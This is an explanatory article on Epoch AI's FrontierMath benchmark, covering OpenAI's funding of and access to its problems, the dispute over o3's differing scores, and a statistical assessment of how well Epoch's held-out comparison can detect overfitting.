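# Epoch AI's check for overfitting by OpenAI models on the FrontierMath benchmark

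## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, used to score and compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, produced it and runs models on it. OpenAI paid for it, owns the 300 problems at its core, and has the solutions to most of them. Because OpenAI also builds some of the models that Epoch scores, people asked whether its models do better on FrontierMath than they would on equally hard problems that the company had never had. In 2025, Epoch compared the scores of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with their scores on problems whose solutions it lacked, and found no clear sign of an advantage.

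### The problems and how a program grades them

Epoch announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians worked on it, including professors, writers of International Mathematical Olympiad questions and Fields medallists. The problems range from heavy computation in number theory to abstract questions in algebraic geometry and category theory, and a typical one takes a specialist hours or days. One published sample asks for a polynomial of degree 19 whose associated curve breaks up into pieces, called irreducible components, with a prescribed structure. At the launch Epoch tried six leading models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

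Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, such as an integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. In the procedure described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The problem writers tried to make the answers "guessproof" by choosing large numbers or complicated objects, so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics.

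Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. That estimate was far too low. The second version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates to June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of problems.

Epoch sorts the problems into tiers by difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level, and gives their shares of the February 2025 set as 20%, 40% and 40%. The shares were 25%, 50% and 25% in a smaller version from November 2024, so the problems added later tended to be harder. Tier 4 is a separate set from mid-2025, with problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The label "research level"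 is a little loose for Tier 3, since Epoch has elsewhere reserved it for Tier 4 and described the hardest problems in Tiers 1–3 as exploratory problems that would suit an advanced graduate student.

In version 1 of the benchmark, Tiers 1–3 had 300 problems, 10 public and 290 private. Tier 4 had 50 problems, 2 public and 48 private. Epoch's reported scores are for the private problems unless it states otherwise.

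### Contamination, overfitting and held-out problems

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a problem published with its answer may well end up in a model's training data. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers, or close variants of them, in that data. It would be especially damaging to a benchmark like FrontierMath, because the program checks only the final answer. A model that had memorised a 12-digit integer would get the point without doing any mathematics. The guessproof design makes answers hard to guess but doesn't stop a model from recalling them. Epoch therefore accepted only new, unpublished problems and kept nearly all of them secret.

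A model overfits a benchmark when it scores higher on the benchmark's problems than on equally hard new ones because those problems shaped its development. This can happen even without contamination. Suppose a developer has the solutions to 80 out of 100 equally hard problems and builds ten versions of a model. It doesn't train on the 80 problems, but it tests every version on them and releases the one that scores highest. That version solves 48 of the 80, or 60%. Its score reflects both ability and luck with those problems, since the developer chose it for that score. The same version solves 9 of the other 20 problems, or 45%. Those 20 are a held-out set, meaning they played no role in the choice. The 15-point gap is only a rough estimate of the overfitting, because a gap that size could easily arise by chance with 20 problems. The same comparison could also have revealed overfitting if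 the developer had trained on the 80 problems.

For FrontierMath, the *accessible set* means the problems whose statements and solutions OpenAI has. The *held-out set* means the problems whose solutions Epoch keeps from OpenAI, though OpenAI still has the statements of those in Tiers 1–3.

### How the funding came to light

When Epoch released the FrontierMath paper in November 2024, it did not name OpenAI as the funder. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement from January 2025, the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked for that permission before the November launch and received it only shortly before OpenAI's next big announcement. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.)

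That announcement came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and reported that it scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. On the same day Epoch posted the fifth version of its paper, which added a sentence quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Epoch did not disclose at that point that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions, an omission it later conceded.

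In January 2025 a contractor who had worked with Epoch complained on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety is often discussed, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements about the problems, and Epoch had told them not to put the material in email or online tools such as Overleaf. The Decoder, citing the post, reported that most of them had assumed their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it.

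Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments and apologised. He wrote that Epoch had told some contributors it had funding from an AI laboratory, but had not done so systematically or named the laboratory. He attributed the lack of disclosure to the contract and said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, especially with the mathematicians. He also confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Besiroglu also said Epoch had a hold-out set that OpenAI had not seen and a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

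The first of these was inaccurate in two ways. The held-out set was not finished. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it, and *bruce's Shortform*, a summary of the affair on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned readers not to take Besiroglu's words to mean that it already existed. No held-out set existed when OpenAI announced its score for o3, so nobody could have checked the score against one. Glazer added that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation. Epoch's clarification later in January revealed the second inaccuracy, which was that OpenAI was going to receive the statements of the held-out problems.

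### The terms for Tiers 1–3

Epoch AI described the arrangement as commissioned work. OpenAI had ordered 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions, except that for a set of 50 problems Epoch was then completing, it would get only the statements. OpenAI would own these 50 as well. Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share problems or answers with anyone else. The contract thus let OpenAI, unlike its competitors, run FrontierMath in-house as often as it liked.

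The held-out set, planned at 50 problems, later grew to 53. Epoch AI states in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, with the solutions to the other 53 held out.

The comparison works best if the held-out and accessible problems are equally hard. In the conflict-of-interest statement that now accompanies the announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch describes the original 50 as solutions added in a then-upcoming version of the benchmark and "randomly withheld". This wording suggests that Epoch drew at random only from the problems added in that version. Those additions contained more Tier 3 problems than the earlier stock did, so the held-out set may be somewhat harder than the accessible one.

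The verbal agreement not to train on the problems is known from Besiroglu's comment. Epoch's clarification covers ownership, access and disclosure, but not this agreement.

Epoch's two accounts of the secrecy are also in tension. Besiroglu had written that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. In the clarification, Epoch stated that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These statements can both be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but allowed it to say that an AI company was paying. In that case, the contract explains only why contributors were not told the name. Epoch was still at fault for many of them not knowing that an AI company was paying at all, and it accepted this when it wrote that its communication should have been "more systematic and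 transparent". It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. Epoch has also changed its practice on access for at least one later project. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for a benchmark of unsolved problems, it offers its answer-checking programs for a fee and commits to granting access uniformly, with no exclusive rights for any company.

### The criticism and OpenAI's denial

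Some of the anger was about consent. Some contributors would probably have declined to help an AI developer, or OpenAI in particular, but they never had the choice. That complaint holds whether or not OpenAI misused any of the problems. The other criticisms are about how much people can trust the scores.

Several people urged Epoch to get OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems put in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders have no obvious way to check whether a company keeps it and developers often fail to notice that test problems are in their training data. The argument for a signed agreement was only that a company that breaks one runs a greater legal risk if a whistleblower comes forward.

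A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, one participant gave the example of a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of another model's solutions and can be used to improve that model. OpenAI could have used FrontierMath to pick the best process reward model, much like choosing among the ten versions in the example above, and so benefited from the problems without training on them. Meyer reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, wanted the company to disclose whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material, or on new data derived from it. When Meyer's article appeared on 21 January, OpenAI had not yet answered the question of whether it had used its access in training o3.

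Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". This goes further than the verbal agreement, because "guide" would cover choosing between versions of a model as well as training, but it applies only to those two models and not to later ones. The timing gives his statement some support, since OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after the benchmark launched, although it may have received problems before the launch. McAleese and Besiroglu both also argued that a laboratory has its own reasons to keep a hard test clean, because its researchers can't use a contaminated one to measure how good their models are. This is a sensible argument about researchers' interests, but it has less force for a company that wants an impressive score for a product announcement.

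The economist Paul Romer based his criticism on that difference. Glazer had written that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer replied that this reasoning applies to academic science, where a proven lie ends a career, but that a technology company may need a false impression to last only until it has pulled ahead of its rivals. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch independently assess o3, but Epoch tested the model in 2025 and published the results.

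Romer's objection to the held-out set is stronger. He pointed out that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI can take the statements and pay other mathematicians, or even the same ones, to solve them. Romer had no evidence that OpenAI had done this or planned to, and it would have required a deliberate deception that a fair number of people would have known about. Still, withholding only the solutions does not rule it out. Epoch was stricter with Tier 4, where it withholds both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems. OpenAI has the other 28 with their solutions.

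## Why OpenAI and Epoch reported different scores for o3

Epoch could not test o3 until OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025, and it published its result two days later. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model had solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced in December. The smaller o4-mini, released with o3, scored higher than o3, at 15% to 19%.

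The drop from 25% to 10% was bound to look suspicious, because it came three months after the funding dispute and OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since a model that solves 10% of such problems would get about 18 out of 180 right, give or take 4, whereas 25% of 180 is 45. But the two tests differed in several other ways, most of which have nothing to do with OpenAI's access.

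### How each side ran its test

OpenAI ran the December test itself. Willison (2024) reported in *Live blog*, written during OpenAI's presentation, that only researchers who applied to do safety testing would get access to the model. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's FrontierMath runs, but thinks OpenAI may have used the 180 problems that made up the benchmark in November 2024.

OpenAI's announcement of o3 contained two scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, according to a comment by Epoch's Elliot Glazer on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 LessWrong post by David Matolcsi. Glazer said Epoch did not know what the higher score meant. His guesses included extreme test-time compute (the computing spent while a model answers, for example on longer reasoning or repeated attempts), tool use, and majority voting, in which the model answers many times and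 its most common answer counts. Epoch's 10% is close to OpenAI's lower score, so the disagreement is about the higher one.

Epoch's April test used the 290 private problems and Epoch's own scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code used to run a model. Each Python program the model ran had to finish within 30 seconds, and nothing carried over from one program to the next. Epoch also limited the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In November 2025, Epoch raised this limit tenfold to 1,000,000 tokens per problem because models were reaching it increasingly often, so the April limit was probably about 100,000.

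### The same gap for o3-mini

OpenAI and Epoch had already reported similarly different scores for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model related to o3. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a prompt to use a Python tool. OpenAI called the numbers provisional. Epoch tested o3-mini at the same effort setting and got 11%.

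| Model | Tester and date | Score | Problems | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, preview | OpenAI, December 2024 | 25.2% | possibly 180 | not known in detail; probably heavy test-time compute |
| o3, released | Epoch, April 2025 | about 10% | 290 | Epoch's scaffold with Python; probably about 100,000 tokens per problem |
| o4-mini | Epoch, April 2025 | 15–19% | 290 | as for the released o3 |
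| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI, January 2025 | over 32% | possibly 180 | Python tool, first attempt; compute not known |
| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch, early 2025 | 11% | full set | Epoch's scaffold |

Access to Python can't fully explain the difference in scores, since Epoch's scaffold also provides it. OpenAI also did not get 32% by giving the model several tries per problem and counting any success. It used that method in a separate run, in which o3-mini reached 20% with eight tries per problem, according to Matolcsi.

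Glazer had seen the reasoning traces, the text the model wrote while working on the problems, from the high-scoring run. He described them as "extremely long". He said the model carried on a kind of dialogue with itself, did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and hallucinations, and backtracked until it found a path it was confident in. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from o3-mini.

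This is the best available evidence that the high score came from long reasoning, since a model that had memorised the answers would probably not make mistakes and then correct them. But it is only a general description of traces that outsiders can't read, and Glazer was still writing up his analysis. It also concerns o3-mini, and the traces from o3's December run may have looked different.

Matolcsi also noticed that o3-mini's success rate varied less with difficulty in OpenAI's test than in Epoch's. In OpenAI's test, the model solved more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems, almost the same rate as on the whole benchmark. If OpenAI used the 180-problem set, a quarter of which was Tier 3, the model solved about 13 of 45 Tier 3 problems (29%) and 45 of 135 easier ones (33%). Epoch tested o3-mini at medium effort and found a much higher success rate in Tier 1 than in Tiers 2 and 3.

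Memorised answers would produce a flat pattern across tiers like OpenAI's, because an integer answer is as easy to recall for a hard problem as for an easy one. Long reasoning could also produce this pattern if the extra time helps most with problems the model can't finish in a short run. Matolcsi guessed that a similar share of the problems in each tier had turned out to be unexpectedly simple for an AI.

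### More compute and a stronger scaffold

In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize also directly measured how much compute alone improved the previewed o3's score, though on a different benchmark, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle, which is more than 500 times as many tokens as Epoch seems to have allowed for a FrontierMath problem.

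OpenAI may have spent much less on FrontierMath, but the ARC test shows how much it was willing to spend to demonstrate o3 that month, and that the spending raised the score. When it released o3 in April, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "if we let it think longer, its performance keeps climbing."

Epoch AI lists the scaffold among the possible reasons for the gap, but its effect is harder to assess because OpenAI's scaffold is internal. A scaffold that let programs run for an hour, for example, could help a good deal with problems in computational number theory, where 30 seconds may be too short. The effects of scaffold and compute are also hard to separate, since a strong scaffold helps largely by using more compute effectively.

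The o3-mini results suggest that compute and scaffold can together account for a gap of this size. There, the score fell by about two thirds between OpenAI's test and Epoch's, a slightly larger drop than for o3, for what was nominally the same model at the same effort setting. (One commenter on Matolcsi's post suspected that OpenAI had scored its best internal version.)

### A different set of problems

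Tier 3 problems made up 40% of Epoch's set, compared with 25% of the 180 problems. This difference would lower any model's score, but a rough calculation shows it can't explain most of the drop.

The different mix of tiers explains the largest share of the gap if the previewed o3 solved no Tier 3 problems. Tiers 1 and 2 made up three quarters of the 180 problems, so o3 would have had to solve a third of the problems in those tiers to score 25%. Those tiers make up 60% of Epoch's set, so solving a third of their problems would give a score of 20%. For the score to fall to 10%, the new problems would also have to be much harder than the old ones within each tier.

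The change of problems probably accounts for only a few points of the difference, and something else for the rest. Even if o3 solved 45 of the 180 problems and failed all 110 additional ones, it would score 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. (The figure would be somewhat lower if some of the problems it solved are among the ten that Epoch has made public.)

OpenAI and Epoch also both tested on problems that contained errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. The 10% and 25% scores may therefore both understate what the models could do, but the errors do little to explain the gap between them.

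### A different model

OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had previewed, as it confirmed to ARC Prize. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) lists the differences. The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepts images. OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and for use in products, and said that the new version did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute.

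The released o3 also did worse than the preview on ARC Prize's puzzles. It solved 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort, while the preview solved 76% in its cheaper configuration. (At high effort, the released o3 failed to return answers to most puzzles, so ARC Prize did not count those results.) OpenAI neither owned nor paid for this benchmark, so the sharp drop makes it easier to believe that the fall on FrontierMath had ordinary causes.

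OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set, and that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, so OpenAI broke no rule, but some of the preview's advantage may have come from training on them. The model, the compute and the training data all changed between ARC Prize's two tests, so the results can't isolate the effect of each change.

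### Training on the shared problems

If OpenAI had trained o3 on FrontierMath solutions, that could have raised the December score, but it would not by itself explain why Epoch's score was so much lower. A model that had learned the answers would still know them when Epoch tested it, and OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems Epoch used. Even a model that owed its entire 25% to memorised answers would score about 20% in Epoch's test if it solved a quarter of those 237 problems and none of the 53 held-out ones.

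Training on the solutions would explain the gap only if something else had changed too. OpenAI could have trained only the preview on the solutions, but Nat McAleese's denial on behalf of the company, if true, rules this out. Alternatively, heavy compute could bring out answers that a model has only half learned. Suppose a model recalls the right integer in one attempt out of twenty and otherwise gives a different wrong answer every time. It will usually fail on a single attempt, but over a thousand attempts the right integer will appear about fifty times and easily win a majority vote. OpenAI's high score would then depend on both the compute and the training, and Epoch's shorter runs would miss most of the effect.

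The size of the gap is therefore poor evidence for or against misuse of the solutions. A model could have scored 25% by using a large compute budget or by having seen the answers. Epoch's 10% score doesn't rule out misuse in the released o3 either, since the score might have been lower without OpenAI's access to the solutions.

Comparing scores within a single test avoids much of this difficulty, because one tester runs one model on both the accessible and the held-out problems with the same scaffold and compute. Training on the solutions should raise the score mainly on the accessible set, whereas extra compute should raise it on both. In ARC Prize's December test, extra compute raised o3's score from 82.8% to 91.5% on 400 public puzzles and from 75.7% to 87.5% on the 100 unpublished ones. The gap between the two sets shrank from about 7 points to 4, so compute can change the size of such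 a gap even though it doesn't favour either set in the way that training on the answers would.

The published figures are not enough to make this comparison for the 25% score. OpenAI produced that score before Epoch had finished the held-out set, using a model that was never released publicly. If OpenAI used the 180 older problems, its run probably included none of the held-out problems, which seem to come from the later additions. Epoch could make the comparison only for the models that OpenAI released in April.

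## The comparison for o3 and o4-mini

Epoch compared o3's and o4-mini's scores on the 237 accessible problems with their scores on the 53 held-out problems and found no clear overfitting. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with so few held-out problems the comparison could easily have missed even a large advantage, and some ways of exploiting OpenAI's access would have raised the scores on both sets.

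### How Epoch ran the models

The held-out set was ready before OpenAI released either model. Epoch's version of the benchmark dates from 28 February 2025. A post from 12 March, apparently written by Epoch and copied on the aggregator Lightnews, mentions "a 53-question holdout set".

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) lists Epoch's runs of both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The different settings may be why o4-mini's score was reported as a range, 15% to 19%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) confirms that Epoch's token limit at the time was 100,000 per problem.

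Epoch probably ran each model once at each setting. By October 2025 it had 52 standard runs on FrontierMath, and Our World in Data lists about as many combinations of model and setting for that period. Epoch had also run o4-mini another 20 times in what it called an open-ended exploration, and the model solved 33% of the problems at least once. It is unclear whether the comparison included those runs, or which effort settings it used.

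Epoch AI's notes on the benchmark and its October newsletter don't give separate o3 or o4-mini scores for the accessible and held-out problems, so they don't show which set each model did better on or by how much. Outsiders can't work this out from the models' transcripts either, because Epoch AI publishes those only for the 10 public problems.

### What 53 held-out problems can reveal

The two sets' sizes and the overall scores allow a rough estimate of what the comparison could have detected. The calculations here are not Epoch's, and they assume one run per model and two equally hard sets. A harder held-out set would produce a gap even without overfitting.

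A model that solves 10% of the problems in each set gets about 24 of the 237 accessible problems right and about 5 of the 53 held-out ones. Chance can easily shift counts this small. The standard error of the gap between the two scores, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. If there is no overfitting, the gap will stay within about twice that, 9 points in either direction, 95% of the time. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant only if it falls outside this margin. Most of the uncertainty comes from the held-out set, since 1/53 is more than four times as large as 1/237.

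| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed overall score | 10% | 17% |
| Held-out problems solved if there is no overfitting | about 5 | about 9 |
| 95% margin on the gap | 9 points | 11 points |
| Held-out problems solved if the shortfall is significant | 0 or 1 | 4 or fewer |
| Chance of a significant gap if nearly half the accessible score comes from memory | about 15% | about 30% |

The last row is the statistical power of the comparison, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose o3 could really solve 6% of problems like these, but had memorised enough answers to score 11% on the accessible set. About 12 of its correct answers would then come from memory, and its overall score would still be about 10%. Epoch would have had only a 15% chance of seeing a significant gap.

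The check could have missed even a model that got most of its score from memorization. If o3 could really solve only 2% of the problems but scored 12% on the accessible set, the chance of a significant gap would be about 70%.

This is why "no clear overfitting" is a much weaker finding than "no overfitting". Even if Epoch had seen no gap for o3, a true gap of 5 points, half of o3's score, would have been well within the margin of error. To show that overfitting was absent or negligible, Epoch would have needed a margin of perhaps 2 or 3 points. At o3's score, with only 53 held-out problems, the margin would stay at 8 points or more no matter how many accessible problems Epoch used.

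Running the models more often would have reduced the margin of error only a little. Epoch later ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the same 290 problems. On average, GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 35% at least once in two runs, a gain of 5.4 points before rounding. If it had had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem on every run, the second run would have added about 21 points. Instead, it mostly solved the same problems and failed the same ones each time. Only about a quarter of the chance variation (5.4 divided by 21) came from luck within a run, and the rest came from which problems happened to be in the set. If o3 behaved similarly, averaging over any number of runs would shrink its 9-point margin of error only to about 8.

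The o3 and o4-mini results are also not two independent tests, because Epoch AI tested both models on the same 53 problems and different models tend to solve the same ones. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, and of the 165 problems solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two groups. If the held-out set happened to contain a few problems that suited language models unusually well, both models would have scored higher on it, which could have hidden overfitting in both.

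### Ways to gain from access, and the gap each would leave

Of the ways OpenAI could use its access, the comparison is best suited to detecting training on the solutions, because such training helps mainly with the problems OpenAI can access. The size of the gap depends on how many answers the model can recall under Epoch's test conditions.

Errors in the benchmark offer another way to check for memorised answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the June 2026 update corrected 123 problems in these tiers and removed 5 more. Some FrontierMath errors are in the answer key, so a model that solves such a problem correctly gets no credit, while one that submits the memorised wrong answer does. If o3 had matched many wrong keys in the accessible set, that would be strong evidence of training on the solutions, without relying on the 53 held-out problems. A few matches would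 be weak evidence, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author.

Choosing model versions or prompts by their scores on the accessible problems would also raise scores on those problems relative to the rest, but probably by too little to notice.

If OpenAI had ten equally capable versions that could each solve 10% of such problems, and released the one that scored highest on the 237, that version's score would exceed its real ability by at most about 3 points on average. With 1,000 versions the figure would be about 6 points, still less than the 9-point margin. Some of that excess would disappear when Epoch tested the model, because luck in one run doesn't carry over to another. A long series of small choices, each guided by the score, could add up to more. If the versions differed in real ability, the selection would also tend to pick a better model, which would legitimately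 score higher on both sets.

Training on similar problems is harder to detect. OpenAI could study FrontierMath, see which areas and techniques come up, and commission or generate thousands of problems of the same kind. The accessible and held-out problems come from the same project and were written to the same rules, so this training should raise scores on both sets without leaving a gap between them.

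It is debatable whether that would be a fault. A student who works through hundreds of problems in algebraic geometry gets better at the subject, and the resulting exam mark reflects real skill. Likewise, if the training also helps a model with equally hard new problems, the model hasn't overfitted in the sense used here. This argument is good when the practice material is broad, but less convincing when the material consists of close copies of benchmark problems with a few constants changed, because a model can then learn a recipe that works for little beyond one problem and its copies. If the copies were all based on accessible problems, they would leave a gap much like the one from training on the solutions. The comparison is therefore most likely to miss this kind of training when the gains are most likely to be real skill.

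A FrontierMath score may still not reflect mathematical ability in general. Practice on problems with a single checkable answer may do little to improve proof writing, and comparing two parts of FrontierMath can't show whether such practice helps.

The most serious gap in the check is that OpenAI could exploit the held-out problem statements. It could pay mathematicians to solve them, as Romer suggested. It could also run a strong model on each statement many times, using far more compute than Epoch allows, and train the next model on the most common answers. Some of those answers would be wrong, but the next model could then give the correct ones within Epoch's limits without having to work them out. Training on close copies of the held-out problems could serve the same purpose.

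Either method would raise the held-out score, and a developer that also trained on the accessible solutions could inflate both scores and leave no gap between them. This would still be overfitting, because the gains would be tied to these particular problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did any of this, but the comparison could not have ruled it out. Epoch would need to test the models on problems whose statements OpenAI had never seen.

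### Similar tests of other models

Other researchers used the same basic design before Epoch. *OpenAI-o1 AB Testing* (2024) tested o1-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on two sets of problems. One set came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are widely available online, and the other came from the Chinese national team's training camp, whose problems are less accessible. The model got 19 of 37 Olympiad problems right (51%) and 24 of 50 training-camp problems (48%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the study took this as evidence that o1-mini solves problems by reasoning rather than by recalling solutions.

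The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The 95% margin on the difference is about 21 points, so o1-mini could have had a large advantage on the Olympiad problems that the test didn't detect. Almost all of the 3-point gap arises because the Olympiad set had a larger share of "search" problems, which are easier than "solve" problems. In both sets, o1-mini scored about 70% on search problems and about 21% on solve problems.

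A much larger test shows that the design can work. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style. Models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new problems. With 1,205 problems, the 95% margin of error on a score of 80% is about 2 points, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

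Most of the effort went into making the new problems as hard as the old ones. The writers aimed for the same number of solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. As a control, the researchers tested two older models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have seen GSM8k. A gap between the sets for those models would have shown that the new problems were harder, but the researchers found almost no difference.

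The Phi and Mistral families had gaps at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k problems word for word also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But a model could memorise problems and still be able to reason. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

The leading models of the time, including OpenAI's, had little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the models' developers may have kept the test problems out of the training data more carefully, or that the models may have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They thought the second explanation more likely, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company seemed unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

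A model that can solve nearly every problem in a test gains little from memorising the answers, so it may show no gap even if its training data included them. But o3 failed about 90% of the FrontierMath problems, so memorised answers could have raised its score a lot. In that respect, FrontierMath is a better place than GSM8k to look for memorisation. The main obstacle is that the held-out set is small.

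Zhang and colleagues also discuss a method that needs no held-out set. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned benchmark problems into small programs that produce a new version, with different numbers, for every test. A model that has memorised only the original answer will fail the new version. The results of that study suggested that even leading models had benefited from contamination on MATH, a public set of competition problems. Epoch could try this on the accessible FrontierMath problems, but changing a constant in a research mathematics problem can make it trivial or far harder, and someone would have to work out each new answer. The method would also miss a model that had learned a procedure for one type of problem, since the procedure would work with the new numbers too.

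The most direct way to find out how large a gap to expect would be to train one copy of o3 on the accessible solutions, leave another copy alone, and have Epoch test both under the same conditions. Only OpenAI could do this with o3, because it has not released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Epoch could try it with an open-weight model, but would need OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone who helped.

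## The same comparison on later OpenAI models

Epoch has published similar comparisons for GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. None did significantly better on the problems OpenAI has access to. On Tier 4, all three did better on the held-out problems. This may only mean that the held-out problems are easier, in which case the comparison could miss overfitting.

### Access to Tier 4

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a set of even harder problems. Epoch AI disclosed this in January 2025, when the set was still being planned. OpenAI doesn't have the statements of the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, and without them it can't pay mathematicians to solve those problems, as it could for the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3.

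Testing makes this separation imperfect, because Epoch has to send the problems to models running on computers that OpenAI controls. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. It ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers "for data security". The problem statements alone don't reveal the answers, and there is no evidence that OpenAI collected the statements. Still, the held-out problems were best hidden from the first models that Epoch tested on them.

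### The published results

| Model and date | Problems | Accessible solved | Held-out solved | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 (two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, early 2026 | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 0.07 |
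| GPT-5.4 Pro, early 2026 | Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | about 0.2 |

A positive gap means the model did better on the accessible problems, as expected from overfitting. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, not from Epoch, and give the probability of a split at least this uneven if the solved problems were scattered at random over the two sets. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from Epoch's percentages.

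Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro once in the web app, with web search and code execution, and once in its own scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different ones in total. Epoch reported that five of the eight were held out, but did not interpret this number. In January 2026 it found that GPT-5 Pro had not received credit for one problem because of a fault in Epoch's grading program, so the total may be nine. The model would still have a higher success rate on the held-out set than on the other problems.

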